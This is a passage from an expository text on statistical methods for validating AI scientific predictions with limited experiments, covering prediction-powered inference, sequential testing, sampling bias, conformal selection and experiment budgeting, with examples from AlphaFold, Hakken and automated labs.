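The laboratory may want a fact about the whole list rather than individual predictions, such as the share of 10,000 candidate proteins that are stable. If the AI predicts that 80% are stable, the laboratory could report that figure, but any bias in the predictions would carry over into it. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025), a review of research that uses predictions in place of data, shows that even highly accurate predictions can give biased results with misleadingly small margins of error. Alternatively, the laboratory could test 200 candidates and ignore the AI's predictions. This avoids the AI's bias but discards any information its predictions carry about the other 9,800.

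Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. They start from the AI's average and use the tested sample to measure how far off it is:

estimate = mean of the AI's predictions + mean of (experiment − prediction) in the tested sample

The first mean covers the whole list, and the second corrects its bias. If the AI is usually too optimistic, the second mean is negative and brings the estimate down. The 95% margin of error is

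± 1.96 × √(V_d / n + V_f / N)

where n is the number of tests, N is the length of the list, V_d is the variance of the differences between experiment and prediction, and V_f is the variance of the predictions. Since N is usually much larger than n, the margin depends mostly on V_d. The better the predictions follow the experiments, the smaller V_d is.

Say the laboratory tests 200 randomly chosen candidates, with these results:

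| | AI calls it stable | AI calls it unstable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment finds it stable | 136 | 4 | 140 |
| Experiment finds it unstable | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

If stable counts as 1 and unstable as 0, the difference between experiment and prediction is −1 for the 24 candidates that were predicted stable but proved unstable, +1 for the 4 that were predicted unstable but proved stable, and 0 for the other 172. The mean difference is (4 − 24)/200 = −0.10, so the estimate is 80% − 10% = 70%.

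The average squared difference is 28/200 = 0.14, and subtracting the square of the mean (0.01) gives V_d = 0.13. V_f is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The margin is therefore 1.96 × √(0.13/200 + 0.16/10,000), or about 5 points.

The 200 tests alone also give 70%, because 140 of the 200 were stable. But their margin is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 6.4 points. To get it down to 5 points without the AI, the laboratory would need about 315 tests, so the predictions were worth about 115 extra experiments. (The two estimates agree here only because the AI happened to call exactly 80% of the sample stable, as it did for the whole list. In a real sample the shares would differ a little, and the correction would allow for that.)

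The method assumes nothing about how the AI works or how accurate it is, so a laboratory can use it even when it can't follow the AI's reasoning. But the method estimates only an average. The laboratory can estimate that about 1,200 of the 8,000 candidates that the AI called stable are unstable (24/160, or 15%), but it doesn't know which ones.

#### The AlphaFold example

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on a real question about proteins. Cells often attach small chemical groups to a protein after building it, which can switch its function on or off. Biologists wanted to know whether these modifications are more common in a protein's disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. An earlier team had used AlphaFold to predict which regions were disordered and treated the predictions as measurements.

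The odds ratio to be estimated is the odds that a modified amino acid lies in a disordered region, divided by the same odds for an unmodified one. A ratio above 1 means that modified amino acids are more likely than unmodified ones to lie in disordered regions. Angelopoulos and colleagues had 10,803 data points with known true labels. In each of 100 trials, they drew a random sample, kept its labels, and hid all the others.

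Treating AlphaFold's predictions as measurements gave an interval that was far too narrow and a ratio that was much too high. The corrected method gave valid intervals that were narrower than those from the labelled sample alone at every sample size tested. It needed 316 labelled points to show that the ratio was above 1, compared with 799 without AlphaFold.

That 60% saving was the largest in the six comparisons. For a model that predicts gene activity in yeast, the saving was only 15% (764 labels instead of 900). How much a laboratory saves depends on the predictor and the question, and the laboratory won't know until it has some test results.

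### When the correction gives no gain

If the predictions are bad enough, the original formula does worse than ignoring them. Suppose the AI in the stability example still called 80% of candidates stable but chose them at random. V_d would rise from 0.13 to 0.37, and the margin would be about 8.5 points, compared with 6.4 from the tests alone. The correction would still remove the bias on average, but it would add noise.

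A later version called PPI++ multiplies the predictions by a weight from 0 (ignoring them) to 1 (trusting them fully), and uses the test results to choose it. In the stability example, the best weight is about 0.74, and the margin falls from 5.1 to 4.8 points. With very large samples, PPI++ does no worse than the tests alone, which is a weaker claim than its developers' statement that it would always improve on them.

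Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, an analysis first released in 2025, worked out what happens in small samples. The laboratory has to estimate the weight from the same few tests that were too few to settle the original question, and any error in the weight adds noise to the result. If both predictions and measurements follow a bell curve, PPI++ helps only when the correlation between them is greater than

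1/√(n − 2)

The threshold is 0.24 for 20 tests and 0.07 for 200. If the predictions are worthless, PPI++ is always slightly worse than the tests alone, but the difference shrinks as n grows.

Real data can be less favourable than the formula implies. AlphaFold's predictions in the disordered-region data have a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels, so by the formula four tests should give some gain. When Mani and colleagues ran the experiment, the gain appeared only at about 10 labels, or 20 for a safer version that splits the sample. The labels are yes-or-no answers, so they do not follow a bell curve.

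They also found that the common version of PPI++ can make the margins of error too narrow. It uses the same tests to choose the weight and to calculate the interval, and the interval always comes out narrower than the one from the tests alone, even when the estimate is no more precise. With 20 labels, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 87% of the time. The safer version chooses the weight on one half of the sample and applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the results. This largely corrects the false precision but raises the threshold to 1/√(n/2 − 2).

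This matters for spot-checks because a laboratory that can afford only twenty experiments is the most tempted to use the AI's predictions in place of missing data. The objection mostly disappears with a few hundred tests and a reasonably good predictor.

With enough tests, a laboratory can also correct different parts of the list separately. Kher, Oikonomou and Zampetakis (2025), in *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference*, point out that predictors are rarely equally accurate everywhere, so a single average correction loses information. Their method groups cases with similar AI errors and corrects each group by its own amount. On six datasets, including the AlphaFold one, the intervals were 4% to 20% narrower than those from PPI++. Narrowing an interval by 20% would otherwise take about 50% more tests.

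### Stopping early

The calculations so far assume that the laboratory fixes the number of tests in advance. The laboratory can often run fewer experiments by checking results as they arrive and stopping once they are clear. This is called sequential testing, and it requires a stopping rule written down beforehand.

Suppose the laboratory would accept the AI at an error rate of 1% and reject it at 10%. It keeps a score, starting at 1, that measures how strongly the test results favour the 1% rate over the 10% rate. A prediction passes with probability 0.99 at the first rate and 0.90 at the second, so each pass multiplies the score by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Each failure divides it by 0.10/0.01, or 10. The laboratory accepts the AI if the score reaches 19 and rejects it if the score falls to 1/19. With these limits, the chance of a wrong decision is about 5% or less at either error rate.

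Thirty-one passes in a row are enough to accept the AI, since 1.1 to the power of 31 is just over 19. One failure raises the requirement to 57 tests, and two failures within the first 19 tests are enough to reject the AI. A fixed plan with the same 5% limits needs 61 tests and accepts the AI if no more than two fail. The sequential plan needs about 40 tests on average if the error rate is 1% and about 25 if it is 10%, so it saves the most when the AI is bad and the laboratory most wants to stop paying for tests.

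The laboratory must choose its stopping rule before it starts testing. If it instead restarts the count after every failure and stops when it gets 60 passes in a row, any AI that is sometimes right will eventually pass. An AI with an error rate of 5% would take about 410 tests on average, and a report that mentioned only the last 60 would look perfect. A less obvious form of the same mistake is to calculate an ordinary 95% interval after each result and stop as soon as it looks good. Each look is another chance for a lucky result, so the probability that the final interval is wrong rises well above 5%.

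The same warning applies to prediction-powered inference, because the margin of error given above is for a fixed number of tests. A laboratory that wants both an estimate and the option to stop early needs intervals that stay valid every time it checks the results, and these are wider. Sequential testing also saves nothing if the experiments all run at the same time. If crystals take a month to grow, the sensible compromise is to test in batches and decide after each one whether to stop.

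### Drawing the sample

Everything in this section depends on the laboratory having chosen its tests at random from the reference class to which it applies the conclusion. Otherwise, (1 − p)^n isn't the probability of all n predictions passing, and the average error in the sample doesn't estimate the average error on the list.

The AI's developers first seal the complete list of predictions. Someone then draws the numbers of the predictions to test, using a source of randomness that neither the developers nor the laboratory can control, such as a public lottery. The draw comes second because a developer who knew the sample in advance could take special care over those sixty predictions.

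With this procedure, the bound holds even if the AI or its developers are trying to deceive the laboratory, because they can't know which predictions the draw will select. If more than about 5% of the list is wrong, the chance that all sixty tests pass is under 5%, wherever the errors are. The bound doesn't rule out a single planted error, which has a 99.4% chance of being left out of the sample.

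How the laboratory draws its sample also matters. Proteins come in families of similar members, and it may be convenient to test ten relatives together. If the laboratory draws six families and tests ten proteins from each, the sixty results may provide less evidence than sixty independent tests. In the worst case, the AI gets each family entirely right or entirely wrong, so the results are equivalent to only six tests and the upper bound is 39% instead of 5%. Drawing sixty proteins individually avoids this problem, even if the AI's errors cluster by family.

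The bound doesn't apply to the AI's next list, or to a later version of the AI. The basic method of Angelopoulos and colleagues has the same limit because it assumes that the tested and untested cases come from the same population. They can relax this assumption only when the two groups differ in certain known ways.

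## What goes wrong when the tested predictions are not chosen at random

Laboratories rarely choose their tests at random. They test the predictions that look most useful or that their equipment can handle, and outsiders learn only about published results. The tested predictions can therefore be much more accurate than the rest, or occasionally less accurate. More tests chosen the same way don't fix this. A laboratory that tests 5,000 of the easiest predictions on its list will know the error rate on easy predictions very precisely, but it still won't know the error rate on the others.

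### Testing the most promising predictions

Hakken, a system from Sony AI, predicts relationships between genes, drugs and diseases that nobody has published yet. Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues (*Hakken*, 2026) trained it on about 7 million relationships that software had extracted from biomedical papers. It outputs statements such as "RAF1 decreases the expression of TNF", each with a confidence score that is meant to be the probability that the statement is true.

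For a laboratory test, the team started from a list of 1,386 genes linked to ageing, which makes 959,805 possible pairs. Hakken produced 1,543,297 hypotheses above its confidence threshold, or about 1.6 per pair (two genes can be related in several ways). The team removed relationships already known, which left 1,524,046, and then kept only the three most confident predictions for each gene, which left 2,804. Biologists picked three they found interesting and relevant, all with confidence scores between 0.83 and 0.86, and an outside laboratory tested them in human cells. The team counted two of the three as supported.

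These three tests are weak evidence about the other 2,801. Even if the biologists had chosen the three at random, one failure would be compatible with an error rate of up to 86%. But their choice was far from random. They presumably relied on their own knowledge of what was plausible, so the result reflects their judgment as well as Hakken's predictions. They also tested no pair that Hakken ranked low, so nobody knows how often an arbitrary pair of ageing genes would have passed.

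The tests were also fairly easy to pass. One prediction was that the gene TP53 "affects" the expression of BAMBI, so a change in either direction would confirm it. A drug that raises the level of TP53's protein increased BAMBI's expression by 16% to 38% at its highest dose, but lower doses reduced it by up to 18%. The RAF1 prediction did specify a direction. One RAF1 inhibitor raised TNF expression, as predicted, but only at the highest dose, and the cells didn't release any more TNF protein. A second inhibitor lowered TNF expression after four hours. The first inhibitor also increased signalling downstream of RAF1, so the rise in TNF might even be evidence for the opposite of the prediction. Besold and colleagues conclude that RAF1 and TNF are functionally related, which is a weaker claim than Hakken's.

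The biologists' choice was still reasonable, because a team that can run only three experiments and wants a discovery should test the three best candidates. But it can't use those results to work out how good the whole list is.

### Testing only what can be measured

Some predictions are much easier to test than others, and the easy ones may be those the AI gets right. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (Williams, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the parts of human proteins for which AlphaFold's confidence score is below 70. Many of these regions look nothing like real protein, with long loops that touch nothing and chemical bonds at impossible angles. Others are folded and packed like ordinary protein, and the team wanted to know whether AlphaFold had predicted those correctly despite its low confidence.

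Williams and colleagues found 551 predictions with a continuous stretch of at least 30 amino acids of this protein-like kind. The Protein Data Bank had a measured structure of the same protein for 129 of them, but only 35 of the measured structures covered a significant part of the low-confidence region. They explain that proteins that fold stably and behave well in experiments tend to be those AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. Checking AlphaFold against the Protein Data Bank therefore mostly tests its confident predictions.

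Leaving predictions untested can hide successes as well as failures. AlphaFold's confidence was low or very low for two parts of a large complex that helps cells start building proteins, yet its predictions matched a structure measured by electron microscopy. Its predictions also matched four newer structures well, but those matches are weaker evidence because the experimenters had used AlphaFold's predictions to build their models.

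Drawing the sample at random doesn't solve this problem, because some of the proteins drawn may not crystallise. If a laboratory draws 60 proteins, gets structures for 40 and finds that 38 match the predictions, the error rate among the measured proteins is 5%. The rate for all 60 could be from 3%, if the other 20 predictions are all right, to 37%, if they are all wrong. The laboratory should report this range, and can narrow it by trying another method on the 20 proteins it couldn't measure. If it replaces them with proteins that crystallise more easily, the results will look complete, but the error rate for the original 60 will be just as uncertain.

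### Failures that nobody publishes

A reader who collects published tests of an AI's predictions sees only the results that someone thought worth writing up. If laboratories test 100 predictions, half of which are right, and publish 90% of the successes but only 20% of the failures, the literature will contain 45 successes and 10 failures. The AI will appear to be right 82% of the time instead of 50%.

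Hakken's data have a similar gap. The software that extracted relationships from papers left out negative statements, so a report that one gene has no effect on another added nothing to the training data. Besold and colleagues trained versions of Hakken on the literature up to 1990, 2000 or 2010 and checked them against the following decade. Because of the gap, they could measure recall, the share of later discoveries that Hakken had predicted, but not how many of its predictions were false. A predicted relationship that never appeared in print might be false, untested, or tested but not published.

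Recall is easy to inflate, because a system that predicted every possible relationship would have a recall of 100%. The team therefore shuffled Hakken's scores among its predictions and measured recall again. Recall fell substantially, to about 24%, so the scores do carry information about future discoveries, but they can't show what share of Hakken's 1.5 million hypotheses are true.

The best protection is to list the tests publicly before running them, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. Readers can then count the tests whose results were never reported.

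### Why an accurate AI can have a low hit rate

The hit rate is the share of the AI's chosen candidates that turn out to be good. It depends on how common good candidates are, as well as on the AI. If one compound in 1,000 works as a drug, and the AI flags 90% of the compounds that work and 1% of those that don't, the results for 100,000 compounds are:

| | Works | Doesn't work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
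| AI flags it | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| AI doesn't flag it | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged compounds work, a hit rate of about 8%. The AI still classifies 99% of all the compounds correctly, but overall accuracy is a poor measure when good candidates are rare, because an AI that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9% of them. The AI is also very useful, because a laboratory that tests the compounds it flags will find a working one about once in every 12 tests instead of once in every 1,000.

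The same AI would have a hit rate of 99% on a test set in which half of the compounds worked. Its developers could honestly report that figure, but a laboratory that expected the same hit rate from its own library would conclude after a few dozen tests that something had gone badly wrong. To reach even a 50% hit rate in the library, the AI would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 of the compounds that don't work.

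Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, used a data set of several thousand molecules, about 3% of which were active against HIV. They applied a standard method that turns a model's scores into answers that are right 90% of the time, then picked every molecule the method labelled "active". About 80% of the picks were wrong. At a 99% confidence level, more than 35% were still wrong.

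The method's error rate stayed within the guaranteed limit, but the guarantee applied only to the average over all molecules. For about nine molecules in ten, its answer was "active or inactive", which can't be wrong. Nearly all of the permitted errors could therefore fall on the molecules it called active, which were the only ones anybody would want to test.

### Why the top-ranked predictions disappoint

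A laboratory that tests the AI's highest-scoring candidates will usually find that they are worse than their scores suggest. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. It happens even if the AI's errors average out to zero over the whole list, because a candidate can reach the top by being good or by being overrated, and the one at the very top is usually both.

Suppose an AI scores 1,000 candidate enzymes whose true activity averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Each score is the true activity plus a random error that averages zero and also has a standard deviation of 10. If the activities and errors both follow bell curves, the highest score will be about 96 on average, but that enzyme's true activity will average only about 73. For an enzyme picked at random, the score and the true activity would be equal on average.

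The correction is to pull every score back towards the average:

expected true value = average + (score − average) × V_t / (V_t + V_e)

where V_t is the variance of the true values and V_e is the variance of the AI's errors. In the example the two are equal, so the correction halves the distance from the average, and 96 becomes 73. A laboratory can estimate both variances by testing a random sample of candidates. If the AI's scores are already calibrated, they include this correction and the laboratory shouldn't apply it again.

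The top enzyme is still the best choice, since 73 is far above 50. But tests of the top candidates can make the list look better than it is, because the typical candidate is much worse. They can also make the AI's scores look more inflated than they are across the list. Hakken's three confidence scores add up to 2.5 expected successes, and the team counted two. Three tests are too few to show whether the curse inflated those scores.

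### Testing doubtful predictions more often

The laboratory can test some kinds of prediction more often than others and correct for this afterwards, as long as it knows each prediction's chance of being tested and chooses which ones to test by random draw.

Say the AI is confident about 9,000 of its 10,000 predictions and doubtful about the other 1,000. The laboratory gives each confident prediction a 1% chance of being tested and each doubtful one an 11% chance:

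| | Predictions | Tested | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 9,000 | 90 | 2 | 2 / 0.01 = 200 |
| Doubtful | 1,000 | 110 | 33 | 33 / 0.11 = 300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 35 | 500 |

The raw error rate in the tests is 35/200, or 17.5%. That is far too high for the whole list, because more than half of the tests went to the doubtful tenth of it. Dividing each error by its chance of being tested and adding up the results gives an estimate of 500 errors, or 5% of the list.

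The division works because an error with a 1% chance of being tested has a 1% chance of adding 100 to the total and a 99% chance of adding nothing. On average it adds 1, which is the correct count for one error. The method requires every prediction to have some chance of being tested. If the laboratory never tests the confident ones, no formula can recover their errors.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, develop this into a general method. To estimate an average over all N predictions, such as the share of candidate proteins that are stable, they use

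estimate = (1/N) × sum of [prediction + T × (experiment − prediction) / π]

where π is the prediction's chance of being tested, and T is 1 if the laboratory tested it and 0 if not. If π is the same for every prediction, this is the prediction-powered estimate from the previous section. Zrnic and Candès instead make π proportional to the size of the error they expect, so that most experiments go where the AI is likely to be wrong. They report that this can save more than 80% of the tests that a method without AI would need.

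The saving depends on how well the AI's confidence tracks its errors, and on how strongly the laboratory relies on it. For the error rate in the example, the 95% margin is

± 1.96 × √(sum over the wrong predictions of (1/π − 1)) / N

With an average of about 200 tests and 500 errors in total, this gives:

| Chance of testing a confident / doubtful prediction | Margin if errors are 200 confident, 300 doubtful | Margin if errors are spread evenly |
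|---|---|---|
| 2% / 2% | 3.1 points | 3.1 points |
| 1% / 11% | 2.9 points | 4.2 points |
| 1.6% / 5.8% | 2.6 points | 3.3 points |

The 11-to-1 ratio hardly improves on equal chances even when the AI's doubts are well founded, because each rare error found among the confident predictions counts as 100 errors. If the AI's confidence is meaningless, the ratio does much worse than equal chances, and the 200 tests are only as informative as about 110 random ones. A milder ratio improves more on equal chances when the doubts are well founded and loses less when the confidence is meaningless.

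Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, make the same criticism of the original method. They warn that it can be brittle when confidence scores are noisy, and that testing in direct proportion to doubt isn't always best. Their method, OPAL, learns from data how steeply the chance of testing should rise with doubt. They tried it on chest X-rays, comparing how common enlarged hearts are in patients over and under 40. With OPAL, each expert reading was worth up to nearly three readings of randomly chosen X-rays in an estimate that didn't use the AI's predictions.

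### Whether models can tell which predictions are reliable

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) tested whether language models can tell which of their predictions about experiments to trust. Specialists wrote 405 questions about the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology papers published after 31 March 2025. Some questions were multiple-choice, some asked for a written answer, and some asked for a number, which counted as correct if it fell within a range the specialists had set. Fifteen models answered without web search. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in each answer and how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment.

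A separate group of human experts, three-quarters of whom had doctorates, answered questions in their own subfields and gave the same kinds of ratings. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time and the experts about 20%, so their overall accuracy was similar.

The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible, while the models' accuracy stayed at around 20% whatever rating they gave. A laboratory that used the models' ratings to choose which predictions to test would have been in the situation shown in the right-hand column of the last table.

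The experts were right only about 20% of the time overall, so the questions on which they were 80% accurate can't have made up more than about a quarter of the total. They could identify some experiments that they were able to predict, but they couldn't predict the results of most.

The models did better on questions that human experts had rated as more feasible. So some results were easier for the models to predict, but the models' own ratings did not show which ones. A laboratory could therefore have the AI make the predictions, ask human specialists to judge how predictable each type of experiment is, and use their judgements to set the chance that each prediction is tested.

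The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the result may not hold for the newer models that have since replaced them. There are also other ways to get a confidence score than asking a model to rate itself from 1 to 5. AlphaFold's developers trained it to estimate its own errors, and Hakken's developers adjusted its scores to match results on held-out data. A laboratory can check any confidence score by testing a few dozen randomly chosen predictions and seeing whether the low-confidence ones fail more often. If they don't, it should give every prediction the same chance of being tested.

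### Choosing a set with few false leads

Weighted testing measures how good the list is, but a drug company usually wants a shortlist. Jin and Candès developed a method for choosing one, now known as conformal selection. It picks candidates so that the expected share of false leads among them is no higher than a limit, q, which the user sets in advance. It works with any AI that scores each candidate, even poorly, although poor scores may leave the shortlist very short or empty.

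In its simplest form, the method has four steps:

1. Draw n candidates at random, test them, and note the AI's scores for the ones that failed. This is the calibration set.
2. For each of the m untested candidates, count the failed calibration candidates with a higher score. Add 1 and divide by n + 1 to get the candidate's p-value. A low p-value means that few failures scored so well.
3. Find the largest number k for which at least k candidates have a p-value of q × k/m or less.
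4. Select every candidate with a p-value at or below that limit.

The third step is a standard procedure for testing many hypotheses at once, named after the statisticians Benjamini and Hochberg. It amounts to estimating how many false leads lie above each possible cut-off score. Take a laboratory with 999 tested candidates, 5,000 untested ones and a limit of 20%. If one failed calibration candidate scored above a certain cut-off, the method counts it as two for caution. Two in 1,000 corresponds to 10 in 5,000, so about 10 of the untested candidates above the cut-off are probably false leads. The laboratory can lower the cut-off until the estimated share of false leads would exceed 20%:

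| Failed calibration candidates above the cut-off | Untested candidates above it | Estimated false leads | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 5 | 13% |
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| 2 | 70 | 15 | 21% |
| 3 | 85 | 20 | 24% |

If still lower cut-offs are no better, the laboratory selects the 60 candidates in the second row. About 80% of the candidates that the simple approach had picked on the HIV data were false leads. Jin and Candès found that their method kept the share of false leads on the same data almost exactly at the chosen limit.

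The method needs a fairly large calibration set. With only 60 tested candidates instead of 999, the smallest possible p-value is 1/61, and the laboratory couldn't select anything unless at least 410 of the 5,000 untested candidates scored higher than every tested candidate that failed. The limit on false leads is also an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so any particular shortlist can exceed it.

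The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that if the tested and untested candidates were shuffled together, only the known results would show which group each came from. Jin and Candès point out that drawing the calibration set at random from a fixed library of molecules ensures this. Using whatever past results are available usually does not. If chemists chose the earlier compounds because they looked promising, or if the new candidates belong to a different chemical family, failures in the two groups may have different scores, which would make the estimated number of false leads wrong.

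Setting the limit in advance can also produce a shortlist of the wrong size. A company that can test 50 candidates in its next round may find that a limit of 10% gives it 8 and a limit of 20% gives it 300. If it tries several limits and keeps the one it likes best, the original guarantee no longer applies. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (Zhu and Simeone, 2026) presents a version that produces a series of shortlists, each with an estimated share of false leads, and lets the user choose among them after seeing the data. The true share divided by the estimated share is at most 1 on average, whichever shortlist the user picks. This version still assumes exchangeability.

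### Keeping some of the tests random

The simplest remedy is to reserve part of the budget for random tests and let the laboratory choose the rest. With 200 experiments, it might test 160 predictions that look promising and 40 drawn at random from all 10,000 sealed predictions. The 40 give an unbiased but imprecise estimate of the list's error rate. If they all pass, the upper bound on that rate is about 7%.

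The random tests also make the other remedies safer. They show whether the AI's confidence scores are informative and how far to lower its top scores. They can also serve as a small calibration set for conformal selection. In weighted testing, they give every prediction at least a 0.4% chance of being tested, so no single error can count as more than 250 errors.

Drawing random tests from the whole list is wasteful when good candidates are very rare. If one compound in 1,000 works, 40 random tests will probably find none, and the laboratory will learn almost nothing about the AI's hit rate. It should then draw most of its random tests from the compounds the AI flagged, which measures the hit rate directly. It still needs to test some unflagged compounds if it wants to know what the AI misses, but it would have to test about 10,000 of them to find one that works. In practice, it may therefore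 have to add compounds it already knows to work to the list and see how many the AI flags.

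## What experiments cost and how to spend the budget

An AI system that has predicted 10,000 protein structures can predict another by running the same program again, which costs almost nothing. Testing the prediction takes people, equipment and often months of waiting, so a laboratory has to decide which kinds of test are worth paying for and how many to run.

### What one test involves

New materials are among the quicker things to test. In solid-state synthesis, chemists heat mixed powders until they react. Yan Zeng of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory says in Chemistry World's *Robotic chemistry lab joins forces with Google AI* that a person usually needs one or two days to do one or two of these syntheses. Working out what the reaction produced takes more time if someone analyses the data by hand.

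A protein crystal structure tends to take longer, because someone has to purify the protein and wait for crystals to form. Under CASP's 2026 timetable, experimenters who offered a target on the final day had just over seven weeks to deliver their data. They already expected to solve those structures soon, so the deadline gives some idea of how long the last stage takes.

A study in cells can't go faster than the cells grow, and an animal study of a long-term effect lasts at least as long as the effect takes to appear. A clinical trial normally comes after both, and needs an ethics review and many patients. By the rule of three, ruling out a side effect that affects more than one patient in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients without any cases. If the AI predicts that a drug will prevent strokes over two years, a trial to confirm it will take at least two years.

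None of these tests has a standard price. A protein that crystallises at the first attempt costs far less than one that needs a hundred, so a laboratory should budget for all the attempts it takes to get an answer, including the failed ones. In 2023, A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days trying to make 58 compounds. It averaged about six experiments per compound, so each answer cost about six times as much as one experiment.

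Some tests may become very cheap at a large scale. The US National Science Foundation has given Northwestern University $20 million for an automated laboratory intended to make and characterise more than 300,000 proteins in four years, according to *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina. If the grant covered everything, each protein would cost about $67. But this is still a plan, and characterising a protein can mean much less than solving its structure.

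### Whether experiments are now the bottleneck

GNoME, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicted 381,000 new stable materials for a public database. A-Lab tried to make its 58 compounds in 17 days. At that pace, it would need about 300 years to try to make all of GNoME's.

Comparisons like this have led many people to conclude that experiments now limit the speed of science. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a computer can often check a candidate solution at negligible cost as soon as another program generates it. AI systems have made progress on old mathematical problems by generating and scoring huge numbers of candidates. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and may give only part of the answer. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating the coming wave of AI-generated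 ideas as the biggest question for science funders.

The best data so far come from Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that includes a survey of more than 600 scientists. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and many reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. 新浪网 gives more of the figures:

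| Answer | Share of scientists |
|---|---|
| Physical experiments and data collection are my main constraint | 24% (30% in physical sciences and engineering) |
| My main constraint has moved to a later stage of research in the past two years | about 43.5% |
| My backlog of untested hypotheses is larger than three years ago | 41% |

Experiments were the most common answer, but about three-quarters of the scientists named something else as their main constraint, so these figures support a weaker claim than people usually make. A growing backlog isn't necessarily a problem. If an AI adds 500 poor ideas to a laboratory's list, the laboratory only has to spend time sorting them. The answers are also the scientists' own impressions, and most of the people who wrote the report work for companies that sell AI.

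Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* argues that researchers are the most important input to science and that AI removes the limit on their number. More researchers would help plan experiments and analyse the results, but those who needed the same X-ray source would still have to wait their turn.

A better objection is that good predictions reduce the number of experiments needed. About 10% of the materials GNoME proposed were stable at the start of its development, and 80% were by the end. If laboratory tests confirmed these rates, finding one stable material would take an average of about 1.25 tests instead of ten. So better AI can speed up discovery even when experiments are the bottleneck. But a laboratory can rely on the higher hit rate only after testing enough predictions to confirm it.

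### When a test pays for itself

A test is worth its price if the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger. Let p be the chance that the prediction is wrong, L the loss that the laboratory would avoid by finding out in time, d the share of errors that the test catches, and C the price of the test. The laboratory should test when

p × d × L > C

Suppose a company is about to spend $5 million developing an enzyme because an AI predicts that it will work in hot water. Testing the prediction costs $50,000. If the test catches every wrong prediction, it saves money on average when the chance that the prediction is wrong is above 1% ($50,000 / $5 million). If it catches only 80% of wrong predictions, the threshold rises to 1.25%.

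The company can estimate p from the AI's track record. Suppose the company has tested 60 randomly chosen predictions from the same list and all passed. If it considered every error rate equally likely beforehand, its best estimate of p is 1/(60 + 2), or 1.6%. That is above 1.25%, so it should still test the enzyme before spending the $5 million. Skipping the test would make sense only after about 80 passes, and only if this enzyme is typical of the list.

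L is easy to get wrong because it includes only losses the test would prevent. If the company would build the factory whatever the test showed, L is zero and the test is worth nothing. If engineers would find the problem anyway after spending the first $500,000, L is only $500,000 and the threshold rises to 12.5%.

The price of a test also includes the cost of waiting for the result. If the test takes six months and each month of delay costs the company $100,000, the total price is $650,000 and the threshold is about 16%. A slow test can be a bad investment even when the laboratory's bill is small. The price should also include the expected cost of abandoning a good project if the test sometimes rejects a correct prediction.

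When a published claim is false, other people may bear much of the loss. Cornelio and colleagues mention the claim that some microbes could live on arsenic, which later work refuted after other scientists had wasted years of resources on it. A laboratory that counts only its own losses will test too little before it publishes, so funders or journals have good reason to pay for some of the tests.

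#### Dividing a fixed budget

A laboratory usually has more worthwhile tests than it can afford. It should then compare how much loss each kind of test prevents per dollar. In this invented example every test catches 80% of errors, and the budget is $100,000:

| Prediction | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Price of a test | Loss prevented per test | Loss prevented by spending the whole budget |
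|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme activity | 20% | $100,000 | $2,000 | $16,000 | $800,000 (50 tests) |
| New material | 10% | $1 million | $20,000 | $80,000 | $400,000 (5 tests) |
| Drug safety in animals | 5% | $5 million | $100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 (1 test) |

All three kinds of test pay for themselves. The animal study prevents the largest loss per test, but the enzyme tests prevent four times as much with the same money, provided that there are at least fifty enzyme predictions that someone will act on. (If the drug's failure would injure patients, it would be wrong to decide this by dollars alone.)

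This calculation includes only what a test shows about one prediction. A randomly chosen test also improves the estimate of p for every other prediction on the list, so some random tests are worth running even when this calculation doesn't justify them.

A laboratory that always buys the cheapest tests will also learn almost nothing about the AI's predictions for animals. A preference for easy tests may already affect which questions scientists ask. 新浪网 reports that nearly half of surveyed scientists said AI was pushing them towards incremental topics with plenty of data and easily checked results.

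### What automated laboratories make cheaper

Robots can make tests much cheaper. Molecule.one, a chemistry company, runs reactions measured in millionths of a litre, in plastic plates with 384 small wells. Its *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction* (2025) reports 12,000 reactions a week over one month, and more than 200,000 in a year.

In October 2026 Google and Molecule.one used this laboratory to test whether an AI could choose and solve its own research problem. They combined Google's Gemini 4 Argon model with Maria, Molecule.one's AI platform, and asked for a new reaction that runs in a single container. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, the system took three days to propose an idea and a detailed plan. The idea was to remove one nitrogen atom from a molecule and join two common building blocks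 by a carbon-carbon bond.

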